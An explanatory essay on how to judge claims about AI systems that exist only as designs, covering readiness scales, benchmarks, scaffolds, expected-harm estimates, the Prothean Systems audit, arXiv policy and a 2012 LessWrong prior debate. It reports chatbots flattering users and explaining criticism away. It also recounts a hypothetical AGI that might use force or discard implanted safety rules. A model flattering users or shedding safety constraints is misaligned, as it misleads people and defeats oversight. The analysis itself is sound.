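# Judging AI systems that exist only as designs: claims of progress and claims of danger

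## What is claimed, and what would count as a test

A *design-only claim* is a claim about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does or will do, made when no one outside the project can run it. People regularly make such claims. Some come from companies, but many come from hobbyists and small independent groups, and what they publish may be a diagram, a white paper or an unfinished program. The promised system is often an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

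Integral AI, which two former Google employees founded in 2021, issued a typical announcement in December 2025, a press release presenting "the world's first AGI-capable model". The company wrote its own three criteria for AGI: the system must learn new skills without existing datasets or human help, it must do so without catastrophic risks or side effects, and it must use no more energy than a person learning the same skill. According to the release, robots acquired new skills in real environments without supervision. The release contains no score, no list of tasks and no outside tester. It mentions an interactive sandbox "showcasing" the model, but the makers control what visitors see in a showcase.

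### Four stages

Claims like this one are easier to judge once a reader knows how far the project has got. At the earliest stage, the project is only a *description*, made up of text, diagrams and perhaps code that does not yet run. A reader can check whether the parts fit together and whether anyone could build the system from the instructions, but has no performance to assess.

In a *demonstration*, the makers show the system running on inputs and under conditions they chose. This is evidence that something ran at least once. Viewers cannot tell how many attempts failed beforehand, or how much a person helped off screen.

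A *working system* is a program that runs and whose behaviour others can observe. They can give it awkward inputs and find out where it fails. In an *independent test*, people outside the project run the system on tasks its makers did not choose, and count the failures as well as the successes. Design-only claims are backed only by a description or a demonstration, even if the document is long or the video is polished.

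### Technology readiness levels

Engineers have had a finer scale for this distance since the 1970s. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived a seven-level version in 1974, and NASA adopted the present nine levels in the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. At level 1, basic science is beginning to be developed towards a use; at level 9, the technology has been proven in operation. Moving from one end to the other usually takes years. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make some jet engines quieter, went from concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a rise that a NASA manager called "almost meteoric". If an engineer proposes a major improvement to a level 9 technology, the improvement starts at level 1 while the old design stays at 9.

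NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* gives a software description and an exit criterion for each level. At level 2, someone has identified a practical application, but it is still speculative, with no experimental proof or detailed analysis to support it. Level 3 requires limited working functions that confirm the critical properties, and level 4 requires the key components to run together. The exit criterion is nearly the same from level 4 to level 8, requiring documented test performance that agrees with analytical predictions. A developer therefore has to predict the system's performance before testing it.

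*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to programs that learn from data. Its version runs from 0 to 9 and specifies the data and reviewers that each level needs. Level 0 consists of literature review, mathematics and whiteboard sketches; it may involve no data, and the only reviewer is the head of the research team. Level 1 involves small experiments on sample data. At level 2 the developers must support their earlier research claims with reproducible results, usually from simulated environments, and at level 4 they need real data. By level 5 the expertise can no longer be confined to the research team, "let alone an individual ML developer", a condition that a one-person project would find hard to meet. Many design-only claims belong at level 0. Of the several scales compared in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness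 Levels* (2022), only the machine-learning version has this level.

Two further rules from Lavin and colleagues matter for small projects. A system's level is that of its least ready part, and changing a component of a deployed system sends the system back to level 7 or earlier.

Suppose a programmer working alone announces a general intelligence with three parts: a language model, a long-term memory, and a module that rewrites the program's own code to improve it. The language model is the *base model*, an existing trained model, usually from a large laboratory, on which a smaller project builds. The code around it is the *scaffold*, which supplies memory, tools and a loop in which to act. A simple scaffold might ask the model for a plan, carry out the plan and feed back the result. The project might move up NASA's scale as follows.

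| What the programmer has | NASA level | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| A forty-page document with diagrams | 2 at most | Description |
| A memory module that retrieves facts from invented conversations as accurately as the document predicted | 3, for the memory alone | Description with one tested part |
| A video of the program solving a puzzle that the programmer picked | No change | Demonstration |
| All three parts running together on small tasks, with results near the predictions | 4 | Demonstration |
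| The whole program doing tasks of the promised kind in realistic conditions, then at full scale | 5, then 6 | Demonstration, until others can run it |
| A download with all the main functions, which strangers run | 7 | Working system |
| A finished and documented version, then successful regular use | 8, then 9 | Working system |

The document rates "2 at most" because NASA's exit criterion for level 1 is a peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research. Published work on language models may meet that criterion for the base model. If nobody has published research that supports the self-rewriting module, the module is still at level 1, and so is the project, because a project is rated by its least ready part. The base model may meanwhile have millions of users and be at level 9, and the fluency that readers notice when they try the program comes mostly from that model.

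The table has no separate row for independent testing. After level 1, NASA's exit criteria require documented results but don't specify who must produce them, and most reviewers in the machine-learning version come from inside the organisation. A team could therefore advance many levels using only its own tests.

### What a test needs

Nobody can test the claim "this is an AGI" without first replacing the label with tasks and a score. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a working system on the market with scores from an outside tester, yet Live Science still asked in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* whether the model had demonstrated general intelligence.

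A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. ARC-AGI-1, for example, gives a system puzzles made of coloured grids and scores the grids it returns. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that maintains it, states as a principle that the test taker must not know what the test will be.

This is why tests use a *held-out test set*, a group of problems that the makers never see, so that a score cannot come from having seen the answers. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that an entry by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on hidden ones, while icecuber, a winning program from the 2020 competition, scored 39% and 17%. Public results alone would have made the two look almost equal. The hidden tasks are somewhat harder, but icecuber's score fell by 22 percentage points, and ARC Prize's current policy accepts a gap of at most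 10 on this benchmark.

Such gaps can arise without cheating. ARC Prize warns that developers can leak information into a program by looking at the evaluation tasks during development or by repeatedly adjusting the program based on its score. A hobbyist who spends six months tuning against a public benchmark has done the latter, probably in good faith. ARC Prize adds that self-reported scores can't be compared directly because they often differ in the choice of tasks and in prompting. It selects a few outside entries for verification, audits their code and runs the programs itself on hidden tasks. It does not verify entries on its community leaderboard by default.

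A score also depends on both the base model and the scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark of small interactive games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal, provider-neutral scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by its provider, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds each on general-assistant tasks and found that scores for the same model differed by up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also came with different tools, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a hobbyist's claim to have got much more out of an existing model by writing better code around it could be true.

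To test whether a particular piece of code deserves the credit, researchers can run an *ablation*, in which they remove or replace that part and measure how much performance drops. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one winner of a milestone prize added machinery to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but got its best run with all the added machinery turned off. The imaginary programmer could do the same with the self-rewriting module. If the score doesn't change, the module contributes nothing measurable on those tasks.

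The remaining safeguard is *preregistration*, publishing a prediction and the planned analysis before running the experiment. Starace predicted in a preregistration that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, and then had to report that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks. The paper also lists departures from the plan, including a submission to the held-out test set that never took place. Without the preregistration, readers could not have noticed the failed prediction or the missing test.

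### "It works" and "it is dangerous"

Everything so far concerns capability. Many announcements carry a claim about danger too, either from the makers, who say that their system is safe or that the world should prepare for it, or from alarmed readers. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For a system that exists only as a design, the probability has two parts, and a rough estimate takes this form:

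expected harm = P(works) × P(harm | works) × size of the harm

P(works) is the chance that the system does what its makers say, and P(harm | works) is the chance that it causes harm if it works. Suppose an observer gives the imaginary project a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, gives a working version a 1 in 10 chance of causing serious harm, and values that harm at $1 billion. The expected harm is $100,000. If a good independent test then raises the chance that it works to 1 in 10, the expected harm rises to $10 million, although nobody has learned anything new about how a working version would behave.

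The 1 in 1,000 is a *prior*, the probability someone gives a claim before weighing its specific evidence. For example, a doctor who knows that a disease affects one patient in a hundred has a prior of 1% before seeing any test results. People usually get priors from a *reference class*, the group of past cases they compare a new claim with. The imaginary project could belong with earlier announcements of AGI, such as a 2012 forum claim that an AGI was nearly finished, or with open-source scaffolds for language models, many of which run. Those groups lead to very different priors, partly because "works" means something different in each.

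The formula leaves out the harm a system could do even if it does not work as claimed. A program that is not a general intelligence can still delete someone's files if its scaffold lets it run commands. A full estimate therefore adds a second term, the chance that the system does not work as claimed multiplied by the chance and size of the harm it could do anyway. For a small project built on a capable base model, this second term may well be larger than the first.

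A project also cannot use its base model's safety record as evidence of its own safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both bare and inside three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes overall, but its effect on individual models could be large. On the same questions about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, one scaffold lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

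### Two ways to be wrong

An observer judging a claim that a design works can reject a sound design or accept one that doesn't work. Both mistakes are usually recoverable. Investors who accept a design that doesn't work lose money, and volunteers lose time. Observers who reject a sound design also lose time, but its author can later prove them wrong with a working system.

Waiting for a working system is riskier when the claim is about danger, because the system that would settle the argument is the one people feared, and it may harm people who had no part in the decision. But accepting an unsupported danger claim leads to needless restrictions, draws attention away from existing hazards, and rewards exaggeration. Bengio and colleagues describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks ineffective or unnecessary regulation and waiting risks serious harm without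 adequate safeguards.

The costs determine how much evidence is enough. A precaution is worth taking when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its price. An observer who puts the project's chance of success at 1 in 1,000 and the expected harm at $100,000 should refuse to invest $50,000 for a possible profit of $1 million, since that bet pays on average only if the chance of success is above about 1 in 21. The same observer should spend $500 on an isolated computer before running the code if isolation would prevent more than 0.5% of the expected harm. A $1 million campaign to stop the project would not be worthwhile, because it would cost more than the entire expected harm.

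All of this depends on the estimate of the harm, which anyone can inflate by imagining a larger catastrophe. If the observer writes $1 trillion instead of $1 billion, the campaign looks cheap, even though the observer has learned nothing new about the project. The size of the harm therefore needs evidence, just as the two probabilities do.

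## Reading the description: faults that can be found without running anything

Most design-only claims come with something to read, such as a paper, a website or published code. A reader who can't run the promised system can still compare the claims with public facts, try the formulas with small numbers and read the code to see what it does. This costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing before paying for tests or precautions.

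### Names that assume the result

AI researchers have had a guide to such reading for fifty years. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote that his field had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of "crackpottery". He wanted his colleagues to keep their weird ideas, which he considered the only route to progress, but to stop making a few specific mistakes. A reader can spot two of these in a system's written description.

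One fault is the *wishful mnemonic*, a name for part of a program that describes what the programmer hopes the part will do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's warning that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is assuming what needs to be proved, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advises calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The computer runs the loop the same way under either name, so the name is not evidence of what the loop can do.

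The imaginary programmer's design from the previous section includes a module that rewrites the program's own code to improve it. We can call that module G0034 and describe only its operations: it sends a file to the base model, asks for a better version and saves the reply. Nobody yet knows whether the reply is better, so describing the module as rewriting code "to improve it" assumed a result that hadn't been shown.

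Large laboratories use wishful names too. Mitchell cites a DeepMind researcher who said that AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, "thought it would win" near the end of a match. She makes the same complaint about benchmarks. By 2021, programs had outscored people on one named the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and a headline reported that a Microsoft model had beaten humans at understanding language, although the test covered only a narrow version of that skill. Sound projects also use wishful names, so such a name is a reason to look closer but does not by itself show that anything is wrong.

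McDermott describes the other mistake in his essay under the heading "Only a Preliminary Version of the Program was Actually Implemented". Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, in a recommendation of the essay also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, writes that McDermott is ridiculing the researcher who acts as though finding the shortcomings of version I of a program were the same as having written version II. This habit inhibits further research, presumably because other people assume the problem is solved and move on.

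A reader can go through a paper and mark each component as built or planned. If the project has published code, each component in the diagram should correspond to a file, and a present-tense sentence about a component without one describes a plan.

Ireson-Paine also summarises a complaint about researchers who expected their problems to disappear once program modules could communicate in natural language. Modern scaffolds do pass English text between their parts, often usefully, but a diagram of a "planner" passing its ideas to a "critic" still doesn't show that the critic catches any errors.

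None of these mistakes implies dishonesty. McDermott admitted to making them himself, and he ended by saying that people in other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults.

### The Prothean Systems audit

Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer who tests databases for a living, read Prothean Systems' claims this way. The small team had announced that it had surpassed AGI and had invited researchers to verify its work, but it had not published the repository they were supposed to use. Kingsbury therefore worked from its posts, white paper, website and other public code. He went public partly because the team said it was looking for investors.

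Prothean's central claim was 100% accuracy on all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the grid-puzzle benchmark, in 0.887 seconds. The public evaluation set has only 120 tasks, so there is no set of 400 to solve. Prothean also said that the benchmark had no training data, but it comes with 1,000 public training tasks. The verification instructions gave a download address that did not exist, in the repository of the older ARC-AGI-1. That benchmark does have 400 public evaluation tasks, so someone may have confused the two versions, but the result would then be for a different and easier test.

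The team also said that its software ran entirely on the user's device, with "no servers" and no uploads. When Kingsbury typed a question into the demo on the website, his browser sent two queries to Wikipedia and ten messages to Firebase, a hosted database service. This check required using the demo, but for the others he could read the code, because a browser has to download a web page's code to run it.

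Prothean advertised a compression system with nine tiers, including "harmonic resonance" and "neural synthesis". The demo made one call to lz-string, an open-source library that uses a variant of a compression method from 1984. The white paper also gives each tier a percentage reduction. The nine percentages add up to 113%, but they are possible if each tier shrinks only what the previous one left, which makes the total reduction about 73%. It is worth looking for a consistent reading like this before calling the figures a mistake.

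A component called Guardian was supposed to validate every operation and keep the system aligned with its user's wishes. In the demo, it searched text for three patterns and added threat points for each: 1 for an email address, 2 for a word such as "password" and 3 for a card number. The program rated any total under 5 as safe. According to the lines of code Kingsbury published, a message containing both an email address and a card number would score 4 and pass.

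The "semantic bridging" feature invited visitors to connect two concepts. Its code counts the letters in both, takes the last digit of the total and divides it by ten. "Tiny" and "little" have ten letters in total, so their similarity is 0. "Cat" and "cement" have nine, so theirs is 0.9. The program uses this number to decide whether to show three, four or five words from the start of a fixed list, which begins "system", "design", "architecture". The variable holding the number is named *similarity*. A neutral name like G0034 would not mislead readers into thinking it measures meaning, though a programmer's comment beside the variable does include the word "simulated".

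#### Two formulas

Prothean's white paper describes a "Radiant Data Tree". In computing, a *tree* is a set of items, or nodes, in which every node except the top one hangs from exactly one other. The height of a tree is the number of links from the top node down to the lowest. A tree with n nodes can have a height of at most n − 1, and reaches that only if the nodes hang in a single chain. The white paper gives this rule:

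depth(n) = φⁿ / √5, rounded to the nearest Fibonacci number

Here φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the Fibonacci numbers are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it. The rule gives the depth of a whole tree, so Kingsbury took "depth" to mean height. For six nodes, φ⁶ is about 17.94. Dividing by √5, about 2.236, gives 8.02, which rounds to 8. The rule therefore gives a six-node tree a height of eight, which would need at least nine nodes.

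| Nodes | Height by Prothean's rule | Greatest possible height |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 55 | 9 |
| 20 | 6,765 | 19 |

The rule may be a garbled version of a true one. In a well-known family of balanced trees, the minimum number of nodes grows roughly as φ raised to the power of the height. Prothean's rule swaps the number of nodes and the height.

The white paper also defines a "transcendence score" that supposedly measures mathematical beauty and emergent capability:

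T = (0.25C + 0.25(1 − M) + 0.3N + 0.2P) × φ mod 1

C stands for complexity handling, M for the memory compression ratio, N for "neural emergence" and P for pattern recognition, each between 0 and 1. "Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part of the result, so no one could use the score to tell a better system from a worse one. Suppose a system has C = 0.6, M = 0.4, N = 0.6 and P = 0.65. The weighted sum is 0.61, and multiplying by 1.618 gives a score of 0.987. If the makers improve P to 0.70 and change nothing else, the sum rises to 0.62, the product is 1.003, and the score falls to 0.003. A system with perfect marks on all four measures would score 0.618, the same as one with a weighted sum of about 0.38.

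Kingsbury shows that the benchmark claim and the tree rule are false as written, whatever Prothean may have built. Kingsbury's code findings concern the demo, and the team could reply that its full system works differently. That reply would be hard to refute without the missing repository, but it would also leave the claim without evidence.

### Why chatbots have multiplied such claims

Kingsbury believed, based on the prose style and the log of changes to the code, that Prothean was largely the product of large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. If so, Prothean is one of many such projects. Writing a white paper with equations, diagrams and sample code used to take weeks of work and some knowledge of the field, which deterred many people who had only a vague idea. A chatbot can now produce one in minutes, whether or not the idea makes sense.

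Chatbots also encourage the author. Their training and their owners' commercial interests push them towards agreeable answers, so someone who develops an idea with one may hear praise where a colleague would have objected. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) describes the typical result. The conversation is long or the chatbot's memory feature is on, and the user has no peer-reviewed work in the area. The discovery often combines several fields, such as physics, AI and consciousness, and words like "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent" are common. Sometimes the chatbot has told the user that having doubts shows the discovery is valid.

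These signs identify a situation in which people often fool themselves, but they don't show whether a particular idea is sound. "Recursive", for example, is an ordinary word in computer science. In an addendum, eggsyntax rejects the view that a chatbot's involvement discredits an idea, noting that scientists already use LLMs to brainstorm, design experiments and outline papers.

### A check for authors, and an objection to it

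The post offers authors a three-step check, starting with a second opinion from a leading model that has never discussed the idea. Memory and personalisation should be off, preferably in a new account. The author decides beforehand how much weight to give the answer, then attaches a description of the project and asks for a critical analysis. The suggested prompt asks whether the work is valid and new, whether the mathematics is correct, and for the model to consider several hypotheses and give each a probability. It does not reveal that the project is the user's own, because models tend to flatter authors. If the answer is critical, the author should not take it back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away.

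This step takes little effort, but the post gives no error rate for it, and a model's verdict is still an opinion about a text. After trying the prompt on more cases, the post's author planned to drop Google's Gemini from the recommended models because its answers were still too flattering.

In step 2, the author states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that could prove it false, preregisters the prediction and analysis, and runs the experiment. Pure mathematics is exempt. If the idea survives, the author can go on to step 3 and write the shortest, clearest version possible, link to the raw data and preregistration, and politely ask for feedback. eggsyntax warns that readers will take the idea less seriously if the author tells them at length how important it is.

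For a design-only claim, step 2 could be a preregistered ablation. The imaginary programmer might predict that the program will solve at least 60 of 100 new tasks with the self-rewriting module and at most 45 without it. If it solves 47 with the module and 46 without it, the claim about the module has failed, however good the design document is.

The post said that ideas need all the parts of step 2 to "qualify as science". Charlie Steiner, a commenter, objected that plenty of real science would fail this standard. Researchers make observational studies, fit curves to data and build instruments without starting from a hypothesis. A theory can be valuable because it makes the same predictions as the current one more simply. Some scientists explain existing results, and others leave the experiment to colleagues. Steiner thought public preregistration was good but not required, and feared that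 an unrealistic test would make the intended readers feel excluded. He would instead ask whether they know the current state of the field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other scientists. He granted that the steps are a good way for an underdog to convince sceptics, because they save the sceptics effort.

In reply, eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the advice, because the post had to be short and a reader who has been fooled would seize on any sentence saying that a falsifiable hypothesis isn't always necessary. The ideas eggsyntax had read were often descriptions too fuzzy to predict anything, which is a more basic problem.

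Steiner is right about science in general, but his objection is weaker against most design-only claims, because "this system will do X" is already a prediction about behaviour, and the designer can often test part of it on an ordinary computer. The objection is stronger when someone proposes a theory of intelligence and promises no particular program. That person can reasonably leave the experiment to others, but then can't claim that the system works.

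### How forums and preprint servers have responded

Some sites where authors post such work now screen it themselves. LessWrong, the discussion forum where the post appeared, keeps a public page of rejected posts with the reason for each. eggsyntax sends unconvinced readers there to look for posts like their own, and points to two labels. One is for writing that seems to come from an "LLM sycophancy trap", and the other is for work that breaks the forum's rule against anything an LLM generated, co-wrote or heavily assisted. That rule saves moderators from judging each idea, but because it depends on how a text was produced, it can also exclude a sound idea that its author could not put into words alone.

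The preprint server arXiv, where researchers share papers before peer review, has tightened its rules four times in a year. In October 2025 its computer science section announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, according to 404 Media. arXiv described the change as enforcement of existing rules. A position paper argues for a view and need not report new results, so a white paper that argues for an AI architecture without reporting any results could well count as one.

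The next change took effect on 21 January 2026, when arXiv began requiring first-time submitters to have an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, Library Learning Space (2026) reports. Before that, an email address from a reputable university or research institute was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the change was a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) describes one of his examples, a four-page paper with fifty subsections, some of them empty.

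In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit LLM output they evidently did not check. Proof includes invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly 150,000 invented references in papers on four preprint servers in 2025 alone. It also quotes Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity and doubts that arXiv's staff could judge so many cases. The Next Web adds that the rule will miss papers that are fluent but wrong. It would also miss the impossible tree in Prothean's formulas, which is a mathematical error rather than a leftover chatbot remark.

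The latest rule, in force since 1 October 2026, limits each person to two submissions per calendar month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the cap a stopgap and attributes it to the rise in monthly submissions from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions came with almost 9,000 support tickets. The Insider reports that the AI section grew more than sixfold in two years and that rejected papers count towards the cap. Xataka puts the number of volunteer moderators at between 150 and 300, which is four to nine papers each per day if all of them worked every day.

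These figures count all submissions, so they measure the moderators' workload but not what share of the growth is worthless. That workload is why moderators need rules they can apply at a glance. Such rules are based on the author's address, contacts and number of papers, none of which depends on whether the idea is right.

### What this costs outsiders with sound ideas

The cap barely affects a hobbyist with one paper. Endorsement is a bigger obstacle. The January rule may have changed less for hobbyists than for new university researchers, though, because someone without an institutional address could not use the old shortcut anyway. In mathematics, *Math Endorsement* lists two conditions for automatic endorsement: an institutional email address and an earlier arXiv paper that a co-author submitted. An independent programmer usually has neither and must persuade a stranger to vouch for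 the work, when more newcomers also need endorsement.

An independent researcher's *Open Letter* (2026) describes one such attempt. In January, the researcher asked arXiv for a provisional route with internal review, disclosed a disability and requested an accommodation. According to the letter, arXiv answered that it could not make exceptions. The letter gives only one side's account and does not show whether the research was sound. The researcher published it on Zenodo, a repository open to anyone, so outsiders can still put their work on record, but they have more trouble getting specialists to read it. Authors at Stanford, by contrast, can get a permanent identifier from the Stanford Digital Repository when arXiv declines a review or position paper.

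Correct work can also fail for reasons other than its content. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* reports that people outside the profession now use AI to solve hard maths problems, and that mathematicians often criticise the resulting papers as shallow. One paper correctly solved a long-open problem but was still described as basically makeshift. A new site, Hexagon, collects AI-generated papers that mathematicians have yet to verify and understand.

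Warnings can also hurt the people who read them. One reader of the LessWrong post recognised their own long-running project in its list of signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". The reader had written to experts and heard nothing back, and decided to prepare the work for peer review because reviewers would at least have to engage with it. It is not known whether the project was any good. An expert with a full inbox can't tell either without reading the work, and so may ignore sound ideas along with worthless ones.

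### How much a clean description is worth

A fault in a description refutes the claim that contains it, but it doesn't always show that the system is bad, since a programmer can write a bad paper about a good program. The benchmark error removed Prothean's main evidence, while a wrong formula in an appendix might not affect anything important.

Finding no faults in a description is weak evidence that the design works, and chatbots have made it weaker. The imaginary project discussed earlier had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. If 90% of designs that work and 10% of designs that don't have descriptions that survive inspection, a clean description is nine times as likely from a working design, and finding one raises the project's chance to about 1 in 112. If chatbots increase that 10% to 50%, a clean description is only 1.8 times as likely from a working design, and the chance rises only to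 about 1 in 556. These percentages are invented, but a coherent paper becomes weaker evidence as more designs that don't work come with one.

Inspection can be more useful if the description makes a claim that could turn out to be false. An outsider can test "The memory module retrieves 95% of stored facts after a thousand conversations" as soon as the code appears, but no result could contradict "The system exhibits emergent coherence."

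## Track records and prior odds

When a description contains nothing testable, an observer can still check how similar claims turned out. People have been announcing general intelligences for decades, and their claims have a long record of failure. In 2012, users of the forum LessWrong tried to turn that record into a probability, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 100,000.

### FinalState's algorithm

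The argument began in the comments on Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend a nonprofit that worked on preventing catastrophe from AGI. One of his complaints was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best serve some purpose. A tool such as Google Maps displays the answer and a person decides what to do, while an agent carries out the action itself. Karnofsky thought an AGI could probably run as a tool and would be far safer that way.

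A user called FinalState replied that this distinction made no sense for his program, the "General Intelligence Algorithm", because tools and agents were both just copies of the algorithm with slightly different settings, inputs and outputs. He said he was putting the finishing touches on the data structures, and he promised a paper as soon as the program was done.

He also argued from the design that the program would be safe. Its one basic value was familiarity, and a program that values familiar things has a reason not to kill them. It would not need to eat or reproduce, so it would lack the instincts that go with those needs. Getting it to do anything took masterful adjustment by someone who understood how it would behave, so nobody could create an evil mastermind by accident. FinalState also believed that most human values follow from the same motivation that drives intelligence. If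 so, the program would acquire them automatically.

Some of the best objections came from FinalState himself. He conceded that a copy might use force to avoid losing something familiar. He said that a programmer could implant reasoning in a copy, but that the copy would drop it if experience showed that it didn't help achieve the copy's goals. An implanted safety rule would therefore last only as long as it was useful to the program. He also thought that a copy's behaviour would be hard to predict exactly without giving the same input to a faster copy, so checking whether the program is safe would mean running it first.

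The rest of the argument depends on facts that only FinalState could check. "Familiarity" may be another wishful mnemonic, the kind of hopeful name McDermott warned about. A program can count how often it has met something without tending to protect it. FinalState said he was open to arguments about risk, but that people who didn't have the algorithm were in no position to tell him what to do first. By that standard, no outsider could criticise a claim about a system that exists only as a design.

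### The rule of succession

Someone asked what probability others would give to FinalState's claim. One commenter answered 0% for a working AGI now, since the program wasn't finished, and 2% for finishing it within a year. Asked why the second number was so high, the commenter cited Laplace's rule of succession and "around fifty failures" in similar or more favourable circumstances. The rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is:

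chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

With no successes in fifty trials, this gives 1/52, or about 1.9%. Dividing successes by trials would give zero, which is too confident because fifty failures can't prove that the fifty-first attempt will fail.

The rule treats the true success rate, p, as unknown. Before any attempts, it counts every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, an assumption known as a *uniform prior*. The failures then count against the higher values. If the rate were 10%, for example, fifty failures in a row would happen only about once in 194 tries. In general the probability of fifty failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰, and the rule takes the average of p with those probabilities as weights. With both integrals running from 0 to 1:

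∫ p(1 − p)⁵⁰ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)⁵⁰ dp = 1/2652 ÷ 1/51 = 1/52

A critic in the thread objected to the uniform prior. An observer who starts with it expects half of all AGI announcements to come true, and gives only a 0.1% chance that fewer than one in a thousand will. The critic thought this chance should be higher, even before anyone had failed. The commenter who had said 2% agreed, but didn't know where to find a better prior and preferred being too conservative to guessing wildly.

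An estimate that errs on the high side is conservative for someone planning precautions, but not for an investor.

The critic suggested looking at past claims to be close to achieving something as difficult and confusing as AGI. A prior based on those claims should give well over a 1 in 10 chance of at least ten failures per success, and well over a 1 in 100 chance of at least a hundred failures per success. The uniform prior puts those chances at about 1 in 11 and 1 in 101.

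According to another, much harsher reply, 2% was too high by perhaps five orders of magnitude for "a random guy on the Internet". That would make the odds 2 in 10 million.

### How much the prior matters

Statisticians often describe priors like these with the *beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b). The two numbers work like imaginary results that the observer adds to the real ones, with a successes and b failures:

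chance of success next time = (a + successes) / (a + b + trials)

Laplace's rule uses the prior Beta(1, 1), equivalent to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Someone who expects success to be rare might choose Beta(0.01, 1), which has only a hundredth of an imaginary success. This prior gives a 93% chance that the success rate is below one in a thousand. The last row of the table uses a still more sceptical prior, chosen to give a probability of success near 2 in 10 million after fifty failures.

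| Starting prior | Before any attempts | After 50 failures | After 500 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1 in 2 | 1 in 52 | 1 in 502 |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1 in 101 | 1 in 5,101 | 1 in 50,101 |
| Beta(0.00001, 1) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5.1 million | 1 in 50 million |

After the same fifty failures, Laplace's rule, which assumes a uniform prior, gives a 1.9% chance of success on the next attempt, while the second prior gives about 2 in 10 million. The failures reduce the two estimates by factors of 26 and 51, but the choice of prior changes the result by a factor of almost 100,000. Someone who started with the uniform prior would need to see about five million failures to reach the second estimate.

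So an observer who quotes 2 in 10 million is mostly reporting a belief held before counting any failures. That belief may be justified, since large, well-funded groups had worked on the problem for decades without success, and one person working alone has fewer resources. But those are arguments about the difficulty of the task, and the observer should defend them separately from the count.

The choice also affects which precautions are worth buying. In the earlier example, a working version of the imaginary programmer's project had a 1 in 10 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. If the project's chance of working is 1 in 52, the expected harm is about $1.9 million. At 1 in 5,101 it is about $20,000, and at 2 in 10 million it is $20. A $500 isolated computer costs far less than the expected harm in the first two cases and 25 times as much in the third, not counting any damage the program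 could do without being an AGI.

### Which failures to count

The number fifty was a guess. One reply gave, as a conservative count of earlier attempts, tens each of academic research programmes, doctoral dissertations and business ventures, and hundreds each of hobbyist and undergraduate projects, none of them successful. If those came to a thousand failures, Laplace's rule would give the next attempt about a 0.1% chance of success.

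The commenter who had used fifty answered that most academic projects, especially by undergraduates, had aimed at *narrow AI*, programs for one kind of task. Their failure to produce a general intelligence would be little evidence about people who were trying to build one. The other side accepted that attempts at general AI were unusual, but pointed out that there would have been many unusual people over sixty years and hundreds of institutions. Only some of those who tried had ever thought they were close, so a reference class of "people who said they were nearly finished" would be smaller than the class of people who tried. The other side still called fifty very generous to FinalState.

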